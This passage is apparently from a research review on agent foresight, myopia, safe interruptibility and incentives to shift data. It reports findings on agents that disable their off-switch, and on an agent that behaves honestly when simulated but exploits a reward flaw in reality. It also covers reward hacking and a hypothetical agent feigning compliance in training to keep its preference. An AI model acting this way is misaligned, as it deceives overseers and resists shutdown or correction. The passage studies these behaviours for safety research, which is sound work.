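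Yet failed attempts differ in how close they come to success. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to cool a mug and put it on the countertop. In one failed attempt, it found the mug and took it towards the fridge. In others, it picked up the wrong object or wandered about. All of these attempts scored 0, even though the agent was still close to success in the first.

Zhou and Li estimate how promising each state is from three things: the milestones the agent has reached, such as holding the right object, how often attempts that pass through similar states succeed, and how often they get stuck in loops. They call the result the state's potential, Φ. An action from state s to state s′ then receives credit of

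γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, a move from a potential of 0.3 to one of 0.5 earns a credit of 0.2, and the reverse move earns −0.2. The method uses this credit only where comparing attempts from the same state gives no signal, and reduces it as the agent starts to succeed.

On WebShop, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with the extra credit bought the right product in 70.3% of tasks, compared with 65.0% under GiGPO. In ALFWorld its success rate rose from 86.7% to 91.1%. The gains were smaller with the 7B model, and the lead over the better version of GiGPO on WebShop was only 0.3 points. Without a reduction in the extra credit during training, the small model's WebShop result fell to 60.4%, worse than with no extra credit.

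Zhou and Li also report that later success rose from 34.6% in the states with the lowest potential to 94.5% in those with the highest. Some of this rise is built in, because potential is calculated partly from past success. Another weakness is that the method depends on somebody knowing what progress looks like, since people listed the milestones and training set only their weights.

Training of this kind teaches an agent to preserve its chances of succeeding at the task. Much like MONA's overseer, it gives early actions a near-term reward for their later usefulness, but it bases that reward partly on what happened later, so it does not offer MONA's protection against multi-step reward hacking. If an unwanted strategy succeeds, the states that lead to it will also gain potential.

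The same experiments also tested two recent commercial models that had not been trained on the tasks. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 64% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 77%, both below the trained 1.5B model. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 bought the right product in only 7% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 20%. These WebShop results are weak evidence of poor look-ahead. The untrained 1.5B model earned a higher average score there than GPT-5.4 (23.1 against 9.3), which suggests that the shop's unusual interface caused much of the difficulty.

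### Agents that work for hours

If language-model agents generally chose greedily, they should fail at long tasks, but the best agents no longer do. METR, which tests what AI models can do, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction may have lowered this by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR did not consider its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

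An agent is unlikely to complete long tasks if it shows the early collapse that Wang and colleagues found. If a task takes 500 decisions and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent must avoid such mistakes in about 99.86% of its decisions to finish half the time. An agent that fell into a trap at its first move more than half the time, and hardly ever recovered, could not come close to that rate. It is therefore hard to argue that the strongest current agents can only reason greedily, though this may still be true of smaller models or models that act without reasoning.

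Chen and colleagues accept the trend as a measurement but not as a law, because researchers dispute whether the figures are comparable between generations of models and whether they carry over to messier work. They also distinguish the model from its harness, the software around it that runs tools, stores notes and retries failed steps. A better harness lets the same model finish longer tasks, so a long time horizon does not necessarily mean that the model itself looks far ahead.

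The hours a person would need for a task are also a poor measure of how many of its choices are irreversible. A long programming task may contain thousands of small decisions, but version control lets an agent restore an earlier copy of its code, and tests reveal many mistakes soon after it makes them. The agent can get through such a task by trying things and undoing the ones that fail. A short task with one irreversible step, such as deleting a customer's only copy of some data, may require more foresight.

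A completion score counts only the options that the task turns out to need. Suppose an agent has to convert a data file to a new format. It can overwrite the original or spend two extra minutes saving a copy first. Without the copy, somebody would need an hour to recreate the original if the user later wanted it back, so saving the copy is worthwhile if the chance of this is greater than one in thirty. But if the test ends as soon as the converted file is correct, an agent that saves a copy and one that doesn't both pass, and the one that saves it is slower. The score leaves out the conditions that make an option valuable, which are uncertainty about what will be wanted and the chance to find out. Empowerment scores, which need no task reward, are one attempt to measure what completion scores leave out.

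Looking further ahead would not make the agent save the copy if nothing after the conversion counted toward its objective, just as it would not make the robot avoid the vase that its reward left out.

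## Whether an agent predicts its own later choices correctly

Even an agent that cares about the distant future has to assume something about who will make its later choices, and how. In the original door example, the room was worth half as much to an agent that would open a door at random. An agent can therefore misjudge its later options just by being wrong about its own later behaviour.

### What three learning rules assume

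Learning algorithms build this assumption into the rule that updates their action values. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning and Sarsa both move the stored value part of the way towards a new estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ × (value of s′) ]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the old value. Q-learning sets the value of s′ to the highest action value there, as if the agent will take the best action next. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes in s′.

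Entropy-regularised learning assumes a deliberately randomised choice. The agent maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. Its best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), and the value of the next state becomes

V(s′) = α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)

where the sum runs over the actions available in s′. If n options are each worth q, this comes to q + α log n. At α = 0.5, ten doors that each pay 1 are worth about 2.15, so the agent prefers them to a single door that pays 2. The bonus disappears as α approaches 0, and the formula then gives the ordinary maximum.

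This bonus gives spare options value. Without it, a third door paying 1.5 adds nothing to a room whose other doors pay 2 and 0, but at α = 1 the third door raises the room's value from 2.13 to 2.55. The agent's average payoff falls from 1.76 to 1.67, because it sometimes opens the third door instead of the best one. The agent predicts its own choices correctly, but its objective rewards variety as well as payoff. If the designer later makes the agent always take the best action, the prediction becomes wrong, because the agent's stored values still include a bonus for choices it will no longer make.

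Sometimes something other than the agent chooses its action. For example, the best action in a later state might give a reward of 10, but with probability 0.1 an override forces an action that gives −20. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the state at 10, the reward for the best action, while Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the agent could get 8 elsewhere, it would choose the state with the override under Q-learning but avoid it under Sarsa. Entropy-regularised learning at α = 1 leads to the same choice as Q-learning, because an agent choosing for itself would almost never pick an action worth −20.

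This disagreement depends on how the designer records the override. If the data show the forced action, Q-learning assigns the −20 to that action and assumes the agent will not choose it. But if the data show the agent choosing the good action and then losing 20, Q-learning averages the two outcomes and also gives 7.

### Interruptions that the agent should not learn from

People may want to stop a robot without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it inside. These interruptions cut the average reward for carrying in a box from 1 to 0.5, which gives the robot an unintended reason to stay indoors.

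Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. If I(s) says whether the operator calls for an interruption in state s, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect, the agent acts according to

θ I(s) πᴵᴺᵀ + (1 − θ I(s)) π

where π is its own policy and πᴵᴺᵀ is the interruption policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if no interruption ever came again. Orseau and Armstrong require this even as θ rises to 1. However, θ has to rise slowly, because an agent that the operator always stopped at the same place might never learn what lies beyond it.

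"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. An algorithm is safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from learning the policy that would be optimal without them. Without interruptions, the two algorithms eventually agree, because the agent explores less and less and increasingly takes the best action. Interruptions do not fade as exploration does, so Sarsa keeps learning the value of a policy that includes them.

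The proof for Sarsa uses two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to the second state for a reward of 1. Without interruptions, it can then keep receiving 1 per step, so moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. In the second state, an interruption forces an action that gives a reward of 0. Once θ reaches 0.5, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays in the first state and is never interrupted.

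A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When Safe Sarsa updates a value, it draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption forced. Orseau and Armstrong also construct a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself.

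The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover irreversible losses. Safe interruptibility also gives the agent no reason to keep its off-switch working. If the switch stood on the shortest path across the room, an agent that expected no interruptions would have no more reason to avoid it than to avoid the vase. The method is also unsuitable for planned interruptions. A robot that people shut down at two o'clock every night should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it won't if it acts as though the shutdown will never happen.

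### When something changes the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis beyond interruptions to safety constraints, faulty motors and damage that an agent does to itself. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the standard model, a function

P(a | π, s)

that gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. In the standard model this is simply the probability that the policy itself gives to a. The function can depend on the whole policy and not just on the choice in the present state, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it continue.

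The four algorithms compared were Empirical Sarsa, Virtual Sarsa, Q-learning and an evolution strategy. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that takes place, while Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action from the agent's own policy. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps variations that earn more reward.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the one it did not choose. Doing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 and 3, respectively. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, which carries a penalty of 3.

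Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of getting the other task.

| Algorithm | Chosen task | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
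| Evolution strategy | Reality | honest | exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned the policy that would be best without a supervisor, and the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa learned to expect an abort in the real task, so it went to the simulation. But it did worse than an honest agent, which would average 1.8, because it accounts for modifications only at later steps. It chooses its present action as if that action will go through, and it does not connect exploiting the flaw in simulation with being stopped in reality.

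Only the evolution strategy maximised reward. It behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the reward in reality, which Langlois and Everitt compare to a "treacherous turn". They consider the two lowest-scoring algorithms arguably preferable, because those agents reveal the flaw to the supervisor. Results about shutdown avoidance by optimal policies do not necessarily apply to every trained agent, because some algorithms learn a policy that is optimal only for an environment without the modification.

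### Why on-policy and off-policy do not settle it

Jan Leike and colleagues had earlier found that Sarsa adapted to changes in its actions while Q-learning ignored them. They suspected that this was because Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas an off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another.

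An agent's learned behaviour depends on what its algorithm assumes about later actions. Langlois and Everitt show that whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict this behaviour. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy, but they end up with the same behaviour because both assume that the agent's own choices will take effect. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are also on-policy, but they behave differently from Virtual Sarsa and from each other.

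Learning from the actions that take place does not guarantee a correct prediction either, because sometimes no prediction is stable. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the agent's policy is to choose action 3 every time, the environment replaces that action with action 2. With γ = 0.9, an agent that expects to choose action 1 next time values action 3 at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it prefers action 3. But if it then chooses action 3 every time, the environment will force action 2 next, which lowers the value of action 3 to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the agent prefers action 1 again. Mixing actions 1 and 3 doesn't help, because action 3 is then still worth more than the 2 from action 1, so the agent prefers to choose action 3 every time.

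The theory also leaves out policy-gradient methods, an important family that includes PPO and GRPO, which developers commonly use to train language models. One such method, REINFORCE, behaved unlike the other four algorithms in a further test where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. It averaged −0.54, while Q-learning averaged −0.46 and the evolution strategy averaged 0.55. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of REINFORCE to later work, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-gradient methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

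### When an agent should ignore the change

Whether ignoring a modification is a defect depends on what causes the modification. Langlois and Everitt also tested the four algorithms in two gridworlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off-switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent moves at random 90% of the time, mostly away from the goal.

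| Algorithm | Disables its off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

The designers want the agent neither to disable the off-switch nor to drink, but every algorithm gets one task right and the other wrong. An agent that assumes its choices will take effect has nothing to gain from disabling the switch, but the same assumption means it does not expect to stagger after drinking. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa sometimes changed strategies in the off-switch task, probably because of its fixed learning rate.

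Designers can get both tasks right by recording the two changes differently. If they record the whisky's effect as a result of the action the agent intended, Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. They can continue to record interruptions as changed actions, which Q-learning will ignore. But somebody has to decide beforehand which changes the agent should learn from. The method also fails if a supervisor examines the whole policy, because the change then depends on more than the agent's choice in the present state.

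Whether the modification will continue after training also matters. If a guard stops a self-driving car from leaving the road during training, a car that learns to rely on the guard may be dangerous without it. In the override example, going to the state that offers 10 is worth 7 if the override continues and 10 if it ends. If the override continues with probability q, the expected value is 10 − 3q, which exceeds the alternative's 8 when q is below two thirds. Sarsa's caution is therefore the better choice only when q is above two thirds.

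*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to make an agent ignore one chosen event by changing its reward. Whenever the event happens, the agent receives a fixed amount c, whatever it has done. Suppose a random draw decides in advance whether there will be an override, with probability 0.1. The agent then compares 0.9 × 10 + 0.1c with 0.9 × 8 + 0.1c. The 0.1c terms cancel, so the agent chooses as if overrides never happened. Unlike a choice of algorithm, this lets the designer make the agent ignore overrides without changing how it treats the whisky. The method works only if the agent cannot influence the probability of the event, because otherwise it could gain by causing or preventing the event.

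### Preferences that change with time

An agent's own preferences can also shift over time, leading it to make later choices that it would not want now. The standard example is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + d). Economists use it to describe people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but who change their minds when they can have the $100 today or the $110 tomorrow.

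Suppose an agent can have 10 on one day or 18 two days later. Its valuation depends on how far off the smaller reward is:

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 10 | Value of 18 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 18 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.60 | 18 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 10 |

When two rewards get closer and nothing else about them changes, geometric discounting multiplies both values by the same factor each day, so their order never changes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the discount depends only on how far away a reward is, people will always carry out their earlier plans only if the discount rate is constant.

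In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) extended this result to agents whose discounting also changes with age. Such an agent is time-consistent only if, at every age, it weights the remaining dates in the same proportions as it did at the start. An agent that counts all rewards up to a fixed date meets this condition, but one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead does not.

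The second agent can do extremely badly. Suppose it counts only rewards from the present step and the next, and can collect a single reward worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step it prefers to wait until the next one, so it never collects the reward. Hutter's average-reward agent also waited for ever, but this agent does so with a horizon of only two steps.

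Planners that repeatedly search a fixed number of moves ahead, such as FLARE, have a moving horizon of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious problems seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games keep offering larger rewards for waiting. They also prove that the loss is small when the agent's discount weights change little from step to step. Rounding errors therefore do little harm, and the same is true of cutting off a consistent discount at a great enough depth.

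Trained agents can also become inconsistent without anyone trying to imitate human preferences. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) points out that any change to a consistent objective may make it inconsistent.

### Paying to remove an option

An agent with shifting preferences can be a naive or a sophisticated planner. A naive planner expects to keep to its present plan. Six days before the smaller reward, it plans to wait for the 18, but on the fifth day it switches to the 10. A sophisticated planner predicts that it will make this switch if both rewards remain available, and so end up with the 10, which is worth only 1.43 to it six days ahead.

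The sophisticated planner would therefore like to prevent its own later choice. Removing the smaller reward would ensure that it gets the 18, which is now worth 2.00, so it would give up as much as 0.57 of immediate reward to remove it. Strotz called this precommitment, and opened his paper with Odysseus asking to be tied to the mast. An extra option can't make an agent worse off if the agent will always choose by its present standards, because it can ignore the option. For this planner, though, the option of taking the 10 has a negative value. A penalty on lost options, such as relative reachability, would discourage the planner from removing it.

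An agent that cannot commit to a plan in advance can choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and work backwards from the last player. In their example, the agent can stop at once for a reward of 4, or receive 1 and continue to a second choice. If it continues, it can either take 3 immediately, or take 1 and get 3 a step later. At the first step, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

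| Plan | Rewards | Value at the first step | Value at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent continues because it expects 9, then changes its plan and ends up with 5 by its original standard. The sophisticated agent correctly predicts how it would use its later options, so it gives them up by stopping at once and gets 8.

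*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency an artefact of bad planning, in which an agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This describes the naive agent well, but the sophisticated agent anticipates its actions correctly and its earlier and later preferences still conflict. It can avoid making plans it will break, but it cannot follow the plan worth 9 unless it can bind itself. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) adds that such an agent still favours its present self, so it can act suboptimally even when fully aware of its bias.

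Naive agents may learn from experience. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) studies an agent that must decide when to stop and gives extra weight to immediate costs. The agent observes when it actually stops, revises its strategy to fit, and reaches the sophisticated strategy after a limited number of rounds. Sarsa similarly replaces an assumption about the next choice with an observation of it.

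Even a fully sophisticated agent may not find a single correct prediction of its later choices. In the example of the growing reward, the agent with a two-step horizon has two consistent ways to behave. If it expects to collect at every even step, it waits at the first step and collects 2/3 at the second. If it expects to collect at every odd step, it collects 1/2 immediately. In both cases the agent acts as it predicted and does better than the naive agent, which waits forever. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent could choose the better pattern at the first step, since it moves first. They still regard the ambiguity as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounting from the start.

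## Whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted agents

A discount factor of 0 avoids these conflicts between earlier and later preferences, because an agent that values only the next reward has no later plans to break. But the discount factor is a setting of the training algorithm, and an agent trained with a discount factor of 0 may still value later rewards.

Researchers disagree about whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted agents. Some hold that removing later rewards from training removes the incentive to shape the future, which is the reasoning behind MONA. Others reply that agents can become far-sighted in ways that don't depend on the discount factor, for instance when designers train many agents and keep the ones that do best.

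### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran the experiments that began research on this question. Their first example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for example by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake in time and the predicted crash doesn't happen.

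There is an incentive to cause such a shift whenever it would improve performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Short-sighted training hides the incentive without removing it, so the algorithm could learn to act on it if the training method changed.

To find out when this happens, they built very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In the main one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

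| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next by 1, so it increases the discounted return if γ exceeds 0.5, the same threshold as for B in the original door example. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, and the test treats cooperation as a failure, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice of present reward for later reward that the designers did not want the agent to make.

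The basic agent had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting, and learned by REINFORCE with γ = 0. It almost always passed. Cooperating at one step adds 1 to the next step's reward whichever action the agent then takes, so on average the extra reward favours neither action, and defecting still earns 0.5 more.

### Selection by an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, this outer loop scores the learners, replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still updated itself with γ = 0, and the outer loop scored only the reward on the last of the T steps. Even so, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when T was small.

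One reason is that the outer loop scores an agent after the effects of its earlier actions have arrived. An agent that has always cooperated earns 0 on the scoring step, while one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. A large population is also more likely to contain some agents that cooperate by chance.

But agents cooperated even when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five agents all cooperate, earning 0 each, until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, and the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it is now playing against its own earlier defection. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to copy cooperators again. An agent that is cooperating now probably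 also cooperated at the previous step, and the outer loop favours it for that.

A control experiment separated these two explanations. It used REINFORCE as the outer loop, adjusting agents to maximise their total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer period alone were responsible.

A prediction test gave similar results. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best predictions are 0 and 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes the error on the first number at the next. The ordinary learner kept its predictions near 0, while learners under population-based training often gave up immediate accuracy for data that was easier to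 predict later.

### When Q-learning also failed

Q-learning can fail the prisoner's dilemma test without any outer loop. At γ = 0, it stores the average reward that has followed each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent tends to repeat its actions, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. The stored averages can therefore be about equal. When a cooperating agent tries defecting, it earns 0.5, but if it then keeps defecting, each further defection earns −0.5 and lowers the average for defecting again.

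In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. Cooperation persisted in the runs that were continued for 50,000 steps. However, to make this possible, the experimenters had given the agent an artificial memory of receiving −0.5 for defecting and set its first state as though it had just cooperated. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that training with γ = 0 does not guarantee a short-sighted agent, but it gives little reason to expect this failure in ordinary use.

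In *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), Carlsmith concludes from these tests that designers have to examine the details of a training method, and preferably run experiments, before assuming that it ignores later effects.

### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users become more interested in the topics the recommender shows them, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them.

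In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and further. The mix typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Faster learning might itself cause more change in the audience, so the experimenters also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those from population-based training had caused more change above 60% accuracy, but less below it.

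The comparison shows that an outer loop that scores only accuracy can increase the shift in users. The simulation cannot show how much real recommenders change their users, since the experimenters wrote the shift into its rules. The results also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then gives up reward itself, but the benefit goes to the next learner that arrives in that copy. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, although cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and T = 1. Context swapping also prevented every Q-learning failure.

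Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. The copies of the simulation started with the same users but drifted apart, so swaps kept moving each recommender to users who needed different recommendations. Swapping barely affected the shift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when population-based training was not used. Context swapping depends on the copies staying interchangeable, which is hard to ensure when learners can change them.

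### Effects across episodes

Designers usually divide training into episodes, and the discount factor γ applies only to steps within the same episode. A reward in the next episode isn't part of the return, whether γ is 0 or 0.99. A designer therefore can't infer from setting γ to 0 whether the agent will try to influence later episodes. That depends on what else in the training responds to those episodes, and on what the agent has come to care about.

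*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) raised this problem for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If people act on an oracle's predictions, it might score well by making predictions that come true because people believe them. A counterfactual oracle avoids this by separating training from use, as *Problems with counterfactual oracles* explains. In training episodes, nobody reads the answer and an automated system scores it. People read the answers in the other episodes, but the oracle does not learn from those episodes. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a related scheme in which designers pick the training cases at random after the system has decided.

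An answer in a training episode then cannot affect the result that determines its score, but the oracle might still try to lower its error in future episodes. In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter called Ofer described an algorithm that could train the oracle to do this. The algorithm replaces all the model's parameters with random ones whenever the model fails an episode, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

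This algorithm uses only the present episode, but it favours models that make later episodes easier. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time, and another makes its later episodes easier and so succeeds 99% of the time. The first lasts ten episodes on average and the second a hundred. If the random draws produce them equally often, the second will be in place for ten times as many episodes.

Dai pointed out that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts parameters to reduce the error in the current episode, so it moves away from any that increase this error for the sake of later episodes. Ofer agreed, but thought the problem remained for evolutionary algorithms, which copy whatever has survived. The population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested a year later has an outer loop of this kind. Paul Christiano added that most algorithms in use roughly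 converge to optimising reward per episode, though he knew of no mechanical test for this.

Evan Hubinger was more concerned about what the model itself would learn, and suggested that an agent trained with a discount factor might naturally keep applying it after the episode ends. For example, an agent trained at γ = 0.9 in ten-step episodes never learns from a reward eleven steps away, but it would give that reward a weight of about 0.31 if it extended the same pattern. Dai replied that designers could set γ to 0 within episodes too, which would leave nothing to extend. He also expected gradient descent to keep reducing an agent's far-sightedness until none remained.

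Dai's argument holds only when far-sightedness lowers the score in the current episode. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded in training for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. If that goal leads to the same behaviour during the ten minutes as the goal of getting as many coins as possible within them, the reward gives gradient descent no signal to correct it.

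Carlsmith therefore distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designers choose, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring consequences. In Krueger's test, a designer might call each step an episode, but the outer loop makes the incentivised episode longer. One commenter objected that this concept is confused and that it makes some far-sighted outcomes impossible by definition, though they would be better described as rare.

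### Other routes to far-sightedness

Outer loops have the clearest experimental support of any route, though only in small environments. Engineers create a weaker outer loop when they try many training settings and keep the best. Choosing one version from a thousand provides at most about ten bits of information, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter at each update. Carlsmith considers such informal selection too weak to matter much by comparison.

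A reward can also include a forecast of an action's later effects, as MONA's does, and an agent trained one step at a time can then learn to prepare for later steps. It might learn which actions an overseer likes, or forecast the consequences itself. Suppose a programmer rewards a coding agent for each new feature according to how many users the feature is expected to attract. An agent that learns to predict the number of users accurately will score well, and it may end up choosing its actions to increase that number.

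Language models could become far-sighted by imitating people. A model that learns to predict an executive's writing has to reproduce the executive's long-term plans, even though training scores its predictions one token at a time. Language models can write such plans, but it is less clear whether a model that does so has long-term aims of its own or would pursue them in another setting.

Researchers have argued from general principles for several other ways that training could produce long-term goals. Training may favour simple goals, and "collect stamps" is simpler in one respect than "collect stamps until midnight" because it has no time limit. Carlsmith compares training with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years. Carlsmith also thinks that long episodes and training aimed at long tasks make goals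 that extend beyond the episode more likely.

Another argument is that far-sightedness could raise an agent's present score by making deception worthwhile. Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting stamps of any colour, but the agent wants only blue ones. A short-sighted agent would ignore the other colours and score badly. If the agent cares about the future and understands its training, it might collect every colour for now, so that training does not change its preference. Gradient descent could then favour the far-sighted version. But it could instead correct the preference for blue, so the argument must also assume that this correction is harder to make.

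Finally, a short-sighted agent might prepare for the future because of a trade. If someone offered it stamps today in return for arranging a payment tomorrow, it would have a present reason to prepare for tomorrow, and training would reinforce the deal. But gradient descent would work against superrational cooperation with the agent's past and future selves, because that cooperation reduces its present reward.

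### Tests on language models

*Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* describes an attempt to detect far-sightedness from a model's behaviour. Murphy and a co-author (2022) call a language model myopic if it chooses each token only to do well on that token. A non-myopic model might accept a worse score on one token to get a better total over the whole answer. They expected non-myopia in models trained on scores for complete answers.

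Their prompts offered two options, A and B, and told the model to choose each with equal probability. One option contained abuse or false claims and the other was harmless. The experimenters measured only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They reasoned that, because the letters themselves are neutral, a model that avoided the letter of the offensive option must be anticipating what it would have to write afterwards.

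The experiment used over 1,000 prompts, made by combining about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, steered away from the offensive option. The original GPT-3 models gave the options nearly equal probabilities, as the InstructGPT models did on average when both options were of the same kind. OpenAI had trained most of these InstructGPT models to imitate human demonstrations and the models' own highest-rated answers, rather than with the reinforcement learning they are known for.

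The experimenters later realised that a myopic model could behave the same way. If training had taught it to avoid anything close to offensive text, it might avoid the letter "A" because "A" stood next to such text in the prompt. They planned to compare prompts where answering with a letter is enough with prompts that imply the model should repeat the whole option. Stronger steering in the second case would suggest the model was avoiding the later words.

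Some commenters doubted that even this would settle the question. One pointed out that a pure next-token predictor would also steer if the prompt said the assistant never says anything offensive, because an innocuous choice fits that description better. He thought either both cases should count as myopic or neither should. Murphy replied that the cases differ in whether the steering comes from the prompt or from training on whole answers. Another commenter noted that beam search over partial sentences would remove most myopia within a sentence but would hardly make a model more dangerous.

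Others argued that GPT-3 already looks ahead. To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the next word, and GPT-3 gave "a" a much higher probability when the description fitted a tiger. When it fitted an orangutan, the probabilities were about 55% for "a" and 45% for "an", possibly because writers themselves disagree. Murphy agreed that this is a kind of look-ahead but replied that it only helps the model predict the article itself. Choosing a less likely article to make the noun easier to predict would be non-myopic.

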